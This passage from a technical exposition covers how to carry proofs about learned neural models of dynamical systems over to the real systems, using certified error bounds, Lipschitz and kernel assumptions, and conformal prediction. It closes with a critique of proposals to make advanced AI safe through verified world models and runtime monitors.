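The model N(x) = x − x³ − 0.02 differs from x − x³ by 0.02 at every state, so ε = 0.02. The abstraction allows any rate between x − x³ − 0.04 and x − x³.

At x = 0.05, the lowest allowed rate is about 0.0099. This is positive, so no trajectory of the abstraction can cross 0.05 on the way down, and neither can any trajectory of the system. The lowest allowed rate stays positive up to about 0.979, and above 1 even the highest allowed rate is negative. Every trajectory that starts between 0.05 and 2 therefore tends to the range from 0.979 to 1. The engineer can also prove that the system, starting at 0.05, reaches 0.9 within about 5.5 units of time, because that is how long it would take at the lowest allowed rate; it actually takes 3.7.

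At x = 0.01, the allowed rates run from −0.03 to about 0.01. Some trajectories of the abstraction from this point go to the stable state near 1 and others to the one near −1, so the engineer can't prove which one the system reaches. The model alone predicts a single outcome from 0.01, but that prediction is wrong.

A smaller ε would let us prove what happens from more starting states. The network can be wrong by ε, and the disturbance can add another ε in the same direction, so the allowed rates may differ from the true one by up to 2ε. The true rate at 0.01 is almost 0.01, so any network with a proved error bound below about 0.005 is enough to show that the state rises from there.

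The abstraction also completes the proof about the specification that no trajectory starting between 0.5 and 2 ever falls below 0.4. For the model, it was enough that N(0.4) is positive. For the system, N(0.4) has to be greater than ε, and it is, since 0.316 > 0.02. In general, the third condition for a barrier certificate B becomes

∇B(x)·N(x) + ε × (|∂B/∂x₁| + … + |∂B/∂xₙ|) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

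Lyapunov functions carry over less completely. Near the model's resting state, the disturbance is larger than N, so V doesn't have to fall there. The engineer can prove only that trajectories end up in a small set around that state, such as the range from 0.979 to 1.

(Anyone who knows that f is x − x³ can of course check that f(0.05) is positive without a network. The detour is worthwhile when f is much harder to analyse than N, or when N is the model that people will actually use.)

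### Should the error go into the model or the specification?

Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that engineers can also leave the abstract model undisturbed and make the specification stricter. They then have to prove that the model's trajectories stay farther from unsafe states than the largest possible gap between the model and the system.

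In the worked example, this works much worse if the engineer takes the gap from the Grönwall bound. With ε = 0.02 and a one-sided constant of 1, the bound exceeds 1 after about 3.9 units of time. The model's trajectory from 0.05 never rises above 1, so after that the engineer can't prove that the real state is positive. If the disturbance is part of the model, the proof holds for all time, because the flow is stronger than the disturbance at every state from 0.05 to 0.979.

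### Training and checking in a loop

Building a neural abstraction requires proving the bound ε. Abate and colleagues do this with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula that can include arithmetic. They train a ReLU network N on sampled values of f, using the same kind of loop as in the search for certificates. The solver searches the region for a state x where |f(x) − N(x)| > ε, and they add each counterexample and some nearby states to the training data. Once the solver proves that no such state exists, the network and ε form a neural abstraction.

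The solver they used, dReal, can handle sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions. It needs a formula for f because it analyzes the formula, not samples.

Abate and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem only to show that a suitable network exists for any ε, so a search for one can succeed. The loop may still fail to find one. In ten runs on one system with a network of ten hidden units, only five reached an error of 0.5 or less within the five-minute time limit, compared with nine when the network had 20 units.

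After proving the bound, the engineer still has to verify the abstraction. A ReLU network divides the region into pieces and is linear on each one, so the abstraction is a collection of linear systems with a disturbance, plus rules for passing between pieces. Good verification tools already exist for this kind of model, called a hybrid system. The number of pieces could in principle double with every hidden unit, but there are usually far fewer. One network with 12 units had 29 pieces in its region, out of 4,096 conceivable combinations of units being on or off.

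Engineers built such piecewise models for years before anyone used networks for them. Edwards (2024) explains in *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis* that the number of pieces in the older methods grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that adding pieces is easy but how to remove them is less clear. Training a network sets the shapes of the pieces and the linear rule on each at the same time.

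Abate and colleagues compared their networks with a regular mesh of triangles, the higher-dimensional version of joining dots with straight lines. On a model of a jet engine, a mesh of 128 pieces had an error bound of 0.083, while networks with an average of 61 pieces had an average bound of 0.058. On a harder system, a mesh of 8 pieces had a bound of 13.7, while networks with 9 pieces had an average bound of 0.29. Part of this advantage may come from how the bounds are calculated. The mesh's bound is calculated as if f curved as sharply everywhere as it does at its worst point, so the mesh's actual error may be smaller, whereas the solver checked each network's actual error.

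### The comparison with Flow*

Flow* is an established tool that uses Taylor models to compute reachable sets directly from a system's equations. Abate and colleagues tested both methods on six systems, each with a starting set, an unsafe set and a time horizon of 1 to 2 units. The times below are in seconds and include training.

| System | Variables | Flow* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
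| Jet engine | 2 | 1.3 | 215 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 62 | 219 |
| Nested exponential and sine | 2 | failed after 1,034 | 308 |
| Water tank | 1 | no result | 49 |
| Square-root system | 2 | no result | 19 |
| Cube-root system | 2 | no result | 59 |

The last three systems contain a root term whose slope becomes infinite at zero, and their starting sets include that point. Flow* relies on derivatives of f, so it can't handle these systems. The neural abstraction only requires the values of f and N to be close. Two of the three systems were chosen to test this case, so the table doesn't show that neural abstractions succeed more often on typical problems. On the two smooth systems that both methods verified, Flow* was far faster.

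For the first three systems, the solver took most of the time. For the jet engine, it took 194 of the 215 seconds, compared with 19 for training and less than 2 for verifying the finished abstraction. Abate and colleagues call this step one of the main obstacles to handling larger systems and networks.

### Replacing f with lines on small boxes

Mathiesen and colleagues removed much of this obstacle in 2025. The solver is slow because it has to reason about a nonlinear f and a network at once. Their method replaces f with a linear function on each small box, plus a margin that covers the difference:

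1. Cut the region into boxes. On a box with centre c, approximate f by its tangent, f(c) + J(c)(x − c), where J(c) is the matrix of slopes at c.
2. Calculate a range that is certain to contain the difference between f and the tangent throughout the box. If this range is wider than ε, split the box and start again.
3. Add the top of the range to the tangent to get an upper bound on f, and the bottom to get a lower bound. Use a network verifier to search for a state where N is ε or more away from the bound on the opposite side, which is the worst case.
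4. If no such state exists, the error is at most ε everywhere in the box, and the box is certified.
5. If the verifier finds one, calculate f there exactly. If the true error exceeds ε, the state is a real counterexample. Otherwise the margin was too wide, so split the box in two and repeat.

We can follow these steps by hand for the model x − x³ − 0.02, with ε = 0.03 and the box from 0.4 to 0.6. A real run would have a ReLU network instead of this formula. The tangent to f(x) = x − x³ at 0.5 is 0.375 + 0.25(x − 0.5), and f lies below it by at most 0.016. At x = 0.6, the tangent gives an upper bound of 0.4 on f and the model gives 0.364, so the error could be as large as 0.036. This is over the limit of 0.03, but the true error there is only 0.02, so the method splits the box at 0.5. With new tangents, the error is at most 0.0243 on each half, so both pass.

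The method saves time by checking each component of f separately and splitting a box only along variables that enter that component nonlinearly. In the jet engine model, one of the two equations is linear, so its tangent is exact and one box is enough. The boxes are also independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

The method works even for √x, whose slope is infinite at zero. A tangent to √x always lies above the curve, and the gap between them is largest at one end of the box, so two values of √x are enough to find the margin.

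### Results on ten systems

Mathiesen and colleagues tested the method on ten systems, including the six from the comparison with Flow*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 64 units each, much larger than the earlier networks. Because they knew f, they could draw 4,096 new training states in each of 50,000 rounds, or about 200 million in total. Their training loss combined the average error with a small multiple of the largest error in each batch, and they say this greatly reduced the number of samples needed.

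The method certified all ten networks over their whole regions, taking between 0.35 and 95 seconds each on a desktop processor. dReal reached the one-hour time limit on eight of the ten. It finished only on two single-variable systems, and on one of these, the water tank, the new method was about 820 times faster.

The largest system, a spacecraft with a weak engine orbiting the Earth, has seven dimensions. Five are state variables and the other two are the strength and angle of the thrust, so the bound holds for every state and thrust command in the region.

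The larger networks also allowed tighter bounds. For the jet engine, ε fell from 0.039 to 0.012, and for the water tank from 0.097 to 0.007.

A certified ε isn't necessarily small enough to be useful. One of the ten systems is

dx/dt = −x − x³/2 + 0.3 sin(x),

with x between −3 and 3, and its network has a certified ε of 0.165. That is only 1% of the largest rate of change in the region. But the real system moves slowly near its stable state at 0, so there an error of this size matters a lot. In the worst case, the engineer can prove only that trajectories end up within about 0.4 of 0. How small ε has to be depends on the specification and on how slow the flow is in the places that matter for it.

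The new method also gives more information when certification fails. It lists which boxes passed, as it did in the Koopman experiment, whereas dReal returns a single counterexample. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest keeping the system out of the remaining boxes. The transfer proof still works for trajectories that never enter them.

### Certifying one network against another

The method needs linear bounds on f, which CROWN can supply even when f is itself a large neural network. Mathiesen and colleagues used CROWN this way to check a compressed model of the Lorenz system. They trained a network with about 4.2 million parameters on recorded steps of 0.02 units of time, then trained a second network, with about 67,000 parameters, to imitate it. They certified that the two networks never differ by more than 0.6 in any variable within a region 60 units wide in each variable.

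The proof took 89 hours and 13 minutes and used about 3.5 million boxes, which is impressive because the larger network is a far more complicated function than any of the ten formulas. But the bound is loose for a model that makes 50 predictions per unit of time. If each step can add an error of 0.6, the errors could total 30 after one unit of time, even if the system didn't amplify them.

The proof also bounds only the difference between the two networks. If the larger network were within ε₁ of the true step everywhere, the smaller one would be within ε₁ + 0.6 of the true step. But nobody proved such a bound for the larger network, so a safety proof for the smaller network would carry over to the larger one and not to the Lorenz equations.

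### Learned controllers and observers

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies the same idea to a network that imitates a controller. If the network's output differs from the original controller's by at most ε, and the next state changes by at most L times any change in the input, the error acts like a disturbance of at most Lε on the state. Suppose the worked example has an input u and takes steps of 0.1, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1(x(k) − x(k)³ + u). An error of at most 0.05 in the network's output then shifts the next state by at most 0.005. The engineer first chooses the tolerable error, then designs the original controller to withstand the resulting disturbance, and finally constructs a network whose error stays within the limit.

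*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) does something similar for observers, which estimate a system's full state from partial measurements. It bounds the long-run estimation error using three worst-case quantities, including the largest error one network makes when inverting another, and calculates the bound with network verification. On two simulated oscillators, the error stayed below the certified bound in the runs shown.

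Bounding the error over several planning steps seems circular, because the bound holds only on a certain set of states, but the states the system can reach depend on the error. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026), which replaces nonlinear or neural dynamics with linear ones while planning, resolves this by induction. The starting state is known, so the error bound holds at the first step. If the bound has held up to some step, the computed set contains the true state, so a bound calculated over that set also holds at the next step.

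### What the proof takes for granted

Carrying a proof about the model over to the system requires knowing enough about f to bound it between samples. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that their method can work without a formula for f, using only a Lipschitz constant and the value of f at the centre of each box. It then needs many more boxes, for the same reason that joining dots for x − x³ took 2,200 pieces instead of 49.

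The trajectories also have to stay in the region where the bound holds. Abate and colleagues define trajectories only inside the region, so their safety proof doesn't cover a trajectory that leaves and comes back in an unsafe state. The engineer can often use the abstraction to rule this out. In the worked example, every allowed rate points inwards at both ends of the interval, so the system can't leave. For a finite horizon, it is enough that the abstraction's reachable set stays strictly inside the region. A trajectory of the system is also a trajectory of the abstraction until it leaves the region, so it stays in the reachable set and can't get out.

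A proof also needs to allow for the model's error at every moment, not just at the start. Shen and Chou represent sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances by a box around the starting state, and compute the learned model's reachable set from that box. This is sound for the model, but it doesn't cover an error that recurs at each step. Suppose the model x − x³ − 0.02 starts anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. All its trajectories tend to about 0.990, so its reachable set shrinks towards that state and eventually excludes 1, where the real system settles. Shen and Chou's planner repeatedly measures the state and replans, which limits how far such errors can build up. But without a proved bound on |f − N|, the guarantee doesn't extend to the real robot.

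Finally, f has to describe the real machine. The equation for the water tank, dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, assumes a constant inflow and a clear outlet. If the outlet is partly blocked, the real level can rise above any limit the engineer proved from the equation, however small ε is.

Abate and colleagues allow for part of this by including a disturbance of size δ in the system itself. The network's error must then be at most ε − δ, so that ε covers both. If unmodelled effects in the worked example could change the rate by up to 0.005, ε would have to be 0.025. The slowest allowed rate at 0.05 would then be about 0.005, which is still positive, so no trajectory could fall below 0.05. But the bound on unmodelled effects has to come from measurements or knowledge of the machine, because the solver can only compare the network with the equation it was given.

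## What can be proved when the system's equations are unknown?

Methods that prove an error bound for a neural abstraction need a formula for f, or some other limit on how f behaves between samples. For many machines, we have measurements but no formula.

Suppose an engineer cuts the interval from −2 to 2 into 4,000 equal pieces and measures the rate of change at the middle of each, with no noise. All the readings agree with x − x³. They agree just as well with

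x − x³ + 5 cos(1000πx),

because the cosine is zero at the middle of every piece. At x = 0 the first system is at rest, while the second moves at a rate of 5. Replacing the 5 with 500 changes none of the readings, so on their own they put no limit on the rate at 0. Any proof about an unknown system therefore needs an assumption that rules out such alternatives.

### Three kinds of assumption

Samari and colleagues sort the guarantees in this field into three kinds. For systems without randomness, they compare like this:

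| Kind | What the engineer has to know or arrange | Data | What the proof promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The samples are independent draws from one source | Many separate runs | The property holds except on a small share of states, with high confidence |
| Lipschitz | A limit on how fast the function can change | A grid over all the states | The property holds at every state |
| Structural | The form of the equations, or another general property | Often a single recording | The property holds at every state |

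An engineer can use these assumptions in two ways. The indirect approach fits a model and then bounds its error. The direct approach, which takes up most of the survey, checks the conditions of a certificate on the data without fitting a model, so the engineer has no model to use for prediction or planning. The direct approach sometimes needs very little data. To prove that no trajectory starting between 0.5 and 2 ever falls below 0.4, one exact reading of the rate of change at 0.4 is enough, because the engineer only has to know that it is positive. With more variables, the engineer also has to know what happens between readings along the boundary that trajectories must not cross.

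The main statistical method is the scenario approach. The conditions of a certificate must hold at every state, but the engineer chooses its m adjustable coefficients so that they hold at N randomly drawn states. If

N ≥ (2/p) × (ln(1/q) + m + 1),

then with confidence 1 − q, the conditions fail on at most a share p of the distribution that the states came from. (The conditions have to be convex in the coefficients, which they are if the coefficients enter linearly.)

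A general quadratic certificate for a system with twelve variables has 91 coefficients. For a certificate of that size, about 23,000 states are enough to achieve p = 1% and q = one in ten billion, however complicated the system is. But the conditions may fail on 1% of the states, and those could form a thin layer that every trajectory has to cross. No finite sample can reduce p to zero. Each state also has to come from a separate run, so Samari and colleagues consider the method suitable mainly for simulators.

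An engineer who knows the form of a system's equations can prove much more from the same data. If the system is known to be linear, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), a single recording can determine A and B. For example, if a one-variable system goes from 1 to 0.9 with no input, and then from 0.9 to 1.01 with an input of 1, then A is 0.9 and B is 1.01 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2. If the input had been zero both times, B would still be unknown, so the recording has to include enough variety. For a system with twelve state variables and four inputs, the recording needs at least 16 steps. Similar methods exist for systems with polynomial equations.

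Another useful property is monotonicity, which means that trajectories stay in the order they start in. A continuous-time system with one state variable has this property whenever its trajectories can't cross. In the worked example, the trajectories from 0.05 and from 2 are both within a millionth of 1 after 10 units of time. From these two recordings, the engineer can prove that every trajectory starting between 0.05 and 2 is also that close to 1 by then, without needing a figure for the Lipschitz constant. With more variables, monotonicity is a substantial assumption. Samari and colleagues list chemical reactions and transport networks among the areas where monotone systems occur.

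### What a Lipschitz constant costs

Suppose the engineer has trained a model N and can show that the error, f − N, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 20. With 4,000 readings spaced 0.001 apart, every state is within 0.0005 of a reading. The error there can exceed the error at the reading by at most

20 × 0.0005 = 0.01.

If the largest error at any reading is 0.01, the uniform error is at most 0.02. The neural abstraction in the worked example requires this bound, which here comes from measurements instead of a formula.

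The same spacing with six variables, each ranging over 4 units, takes 4,000⁶ readings, or about 4 × 10²¹. At a million readings per second, that would take about 130 million years. (This even assumes that the constant of 20 applies to the largest difference in any one variable. For straight-line distance, the readings would have to be closer together.)

A coarser grid is enough when the property holds by some margin. To prove directly that x rises everywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the engineer can divide this range into 16 equal pieces and measure the rate at the middle of each. The lowest reading is 0.208. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 11, the rate can fall by at most 0.206 between the middle of a piece and its edge, so it stays positive. The engineer can instead measure at random points, but the proof then holds only with high confidence, because the points might leave a large gap.

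The engineer can calculate a Lipschitz constant for the network, whose weights are known, but not for f. The steepest slope between neighbouring readings gives only a lower bound on f's constant. For the 4,000 readings of x − x³, that slope is almost 11, which is correct for that function. But x − x³ + 5 cos(1000πx) produces identical readings, and its steepest slope is about 15,700. A constant that is large enough has to come from knowledge of the machine, such as the greatest force its motor can produce. A system that jumps, like a heater with a thermostat, has no Lipschitz constant.

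### Proving stability from readings

Zhou and colleagues turn this kind of error bound into a proof of stability. One network, N, learns the dynamics, and a second learns a Lyapunov function V together with a controller. The model's error at any state is at most

(K_f + K_N) × δ + α,

where K_f and K_N are the Lipschitz constants of the system and the network, δ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest reading, and α is the largest error at a reading. Multiplying this by the steepest slope of V gives a safety margin. If V falls faster than the margin along the model's trajectories, it also falls along the system's. They check the conditions on V with dReal and retrain on any counterexamples, as in the loop for neural abstractions.

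The solver can't check a small neighbourhood of the resting state. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume the engineer knows the system's linear approximation there, which lets them complete the proof using classical control theory.

They first tested the method on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two variables, using 9 million readings from a square 3 units wide. The error bound was

(3.46 + 5.20) × 0.0005 + 0.0085 ≈ 0.013.

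The slope of V was at most 1.25, so the margin had to exceed 0.016, and they used 0.02. The distance of 0.0005 fits a regular grid of 3,000 by 3,000 readings. Nine million readings at random points would leave gaps with a radius of about 0.002, so the margin would have to exceed 0.03.

The inverted pendulum is harder because it has an input as well as two state variables. Its Lipschitz constant is about 33, but the best available bound for the network's constant was 634. The proof therefore requires a reading within 0.00005 of every combination of state and input that it covers. A grid over the full range of states and inputs would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ readings. Even a grid limited to the inputs that one controller produces would take at least 5 billion.

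Zhou and colleagues also prove an extension of the universal approximation theorem, which says that some network is close to f and has a Lipschitz constant barely above f's own. So a good network for the pendulum with a constant of about 33 exists, but training produced one that they could only bound by 634. (The bound may be much too high, but the proof has to use it.)

In these experiments, Zhou and colleagues knew the true equations but did not give them to the algorithm. They used the equations to generate noise-free readings and to check each V against the real system. V was valid in all three test cases. They leave noisy measurements and systems with many variables to future work.

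### Gaussian processes

A Lipschitz constant limits the slope of f but not how quickly the slope can change. If f is smoother than this limit requires, the engineer may need far fewer readings. A Gaussian process is a model that exploits this smoothness. For each state x, it gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is close to zero at the readings and grows with distance from them. Both depend on a kernel, a formula for how closely the values of f at two states x and y are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2).

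Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, rely on this bound for noise-free readings:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) × √(B² − d).

Here B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the kernel's function space. Narrow spikes and fast oscillations give a function a large norm. d depends on the readings, and setting it to zero is always safe.

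Suppose B is 3. At a state 0.1 away from a single reading, σ is about 0.1, so the error is at most 0.3. With a reading 0.1 away on each side, σ drops to 0.007, and the error is at most about 0.02. A Lipschitz constant of 3 would give a bound of 0.3 in both cases.

The guarantee depends on B, which the engineer can't determine from the readings alone, for the same reason they can't determine a Lipschitz constant that way. Also, the space for the squared exponential kernel contains no polynomials except zero, so no finite B is correct for x − x³.

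Reed and colleagues acknowledge that this space is highly restrictive. They argue that it contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a compact region, and assume that the true dynamics differ from one of these by a negligible amount, such as 10⁻¹⁰. This is universal approximation with kernels instead of networks, and it has the same weakness. The theorem guarantees that a nearby function exists but doesn't bound that function's B. Reed and colleagues say that a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics would give a bound on B, but that constant also has to come from another source.

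### Verification in a learned latent space

Dividing the state space into cells becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, whichever error bound the engineer uses. Reed and colleagues therefore use a network called an encoder to map each state to a point in a two-dimensional latent space, and they do the verification there.

Compression loses information. Suppose the state consists of x and y, their next values are x + y and 0.1x − y, and the encoder keeps only z = x + y. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the next z is 1.1 for the first and 0 for the second. A rule for z therefore has to give a set of possible next values. Reed and colleagues add a hidden variable to the Gaussian process that represents the lost information. They take the lowest and highest predictions over all values of this variable and widen the range by the error bound.

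Next they cut the latent space into cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another if any point in the first might move to the second. If every path of arrows from a cell reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, so does every trajectory of the original system that starts in that cell. To find the unsafe cells, they encode 500,000 samples of each unsafe region and slightly enlarge the encoded set. They designed the encoder so that the enlarged set covers the whole region with high confidence.

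For a system with six variables and no obstacles, the method verified the entire latent space. A similar method applied to the original six variables ran for 51 minutes, and the only starting states from which it could prove that the system reaches the goal were those already in the goal. With an obstacle, the first method verified about 47% of the latent space.

The largest test had 26 variables, two for a simulated robot's position and 24 for its distances to the surroundings in different directions. A neural network steered the robot around obstacles to a goal. In a little under two hours on a desktop processor, Reed and colleagues proved that the robot arrives safely from about 48% of the latent space. The rest includes both safe and unsafe starting states. From one cell near an obstacle, the robot followed one trajectory safely and collided on another.

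The state has 26 variables but only two degrees of freedom, because in a fixed room the robot's position determines all 24 distances. Two latent dimensions can therefore preserve nearly all the information in the state. The result doesn't show that the method would work with 26 independent variables.

The distances also jump when the edge of an obstacle comes into view, so the true function isn't smooth enough for the kernel. Reed and colleagues argue that the version with the hidden variable is still continuous and covers the jumps. They report at least 99.99% confidence for their proofs, but this figure accounts only for the random sampling of the regions, not for the chance that B or the smoothness assumption is wrong.

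### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about f. The engineer takes any trained model and n new cases that played no part in the training, and calculates the size of the model's error in each case. Let Q be the k-th smallest of these errors, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Then the true value lies within Q of the model's next prediction with probability at least 1 − α.

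With 99 errors and α = 0.1, Q is the 90th smallest error. If the next case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than Q. This assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is always true of independent draws from one source.

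The guarantee is an average over new cases and over the cases used for calibration, so it doesn't apply to each state separately. In the worked example, the range could always contain the true value for 90% of the starting states and never contain it for the 10% nearest to 0. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far off the model is when the true value falls outside the range. Samari and colleagues mention variants that hold with high confidence for the particular calibration cases drawn, which makes them more like the guarantees of the scenario approach.

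The guarantee can fail completely under a new controller. Suppose the model's error is 0.01 on 95% of trajectories and 1 on the 5% that pass close to 0. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and α = 0.1, Q is almost certainly 0.01. If the engineer then installs a controller that steers every trajectory close to 0, the error is always 1 and the range never contains the true value. The old and new trajectories are no longer exchangeable, so the engineer has to record new ones under the new controller and calibrate again.

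### Conformal ranges for trajectories

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to train and verify controllers for systems whose dynamics are unknown and may be random. Throughout training, they record new trajectories with the latest controller and retrain their model of the system on them. They adjust the controller to earn more reward while keeping the predicted states, plus a margin for the model's estimated error, away from unsafe states.

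The guarantee applies to one fixed controller. Ma and colleagues calibrate the model's predictions on 1,000 trajectories and allow a 10% chance that a trajectory leaves its predicted ranges at one or more steps. The simplest method divides the 10% equally among the steps. With 1,000 trajectories, this works for at most 100 steps, because with more steps it would have to use the 1,001st smallest error at each step, and there are only 1,000. A second method weights the error at each step and scores each trajectory by its largest weighted error. In most of their tests, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

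They then take 2,000 new starting states and check for each one whether all its predicted ranges avoid the unsafe states. If a share v of them pass, their theorem says that the controller stays safe over the whole horizon with a probability of at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2 × 2,000))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

With their choices of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about (v − 0.03) × 0.855. Even if every starting state passes (v = 1), that is only about 83%.

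Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others in seven simulated settings. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, none of the other controllers had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second). Theirs kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). In the drone tasks, some of the other controllers had good guarantees for long horizons, but only because they had learned to keep the drones almost still. On some tasks the other methods earned more reward, though with much weaker guarantees. All the guarantees assume that the controller can observe the full state.

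An engineer who only wants a probability of safety for a fixed controller can get a better one from a plain test than from the conformal method. If all 1,000 calibration trajectories are safe, the usual calculation for a test with no failures gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of trajectories are unsafe. But the conformal method also gives a set of likely states for each step, which the engineer can use to check a different unsafe region without new recordings, or to see where the controller comes close to danger.

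The theorem also assumes that the 90% guarantee holds for each starting state separately, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average across starting states. All the misses could then fall on starting states that passed the check, so the engineer would have to subtract 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9. The difference is small when nearly all the starting states pass and larger when many fail.

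### Could verified world models make AI systems safe?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose basing the safety of advanced AI systems on proofs about a model of the world. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

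No proof can certify that the model fits the world, just as no proof about the water tank's equation can rule out a blocked outlet. An AI system that acts in society would need a world model that covers people, markets and other AI systems, and nobody knows a reliable error bound for such a model.

The best reply is that the world model doesn't have to be exact. Like a neural abstraction, it can allow a range of outcomes wide enough to include the real one. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so other people can examine and test them. A monitor can then check the model's predictions against the system's behavior during use. In the worked example, with the model x − x³ − 0.02 and an error bound of 0.02, the rate of change at x = 0.5 should be between 0.335 and 0.375. A measured rate of −0.1 would show that the bound is wrong, and the machine could switch to a simpler, more cautious controller.

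This reply is convincing for only some systems. Someone still has to decide how wide the range of outcomes should be, and a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to prove anything useful. A monitor helps only if it notices the problem before the damage is done and a safe alternative exists. If the outlet of a water tank is blocked, the level usually rises slowly enough for someone to close the inflow, but an AI system that has published dangerous information can't take it back. The proposal therefore looks most promising for AI systems with narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings, such as running a chemical plant, where engineers can justify the error bounds from physics and years of measurements.
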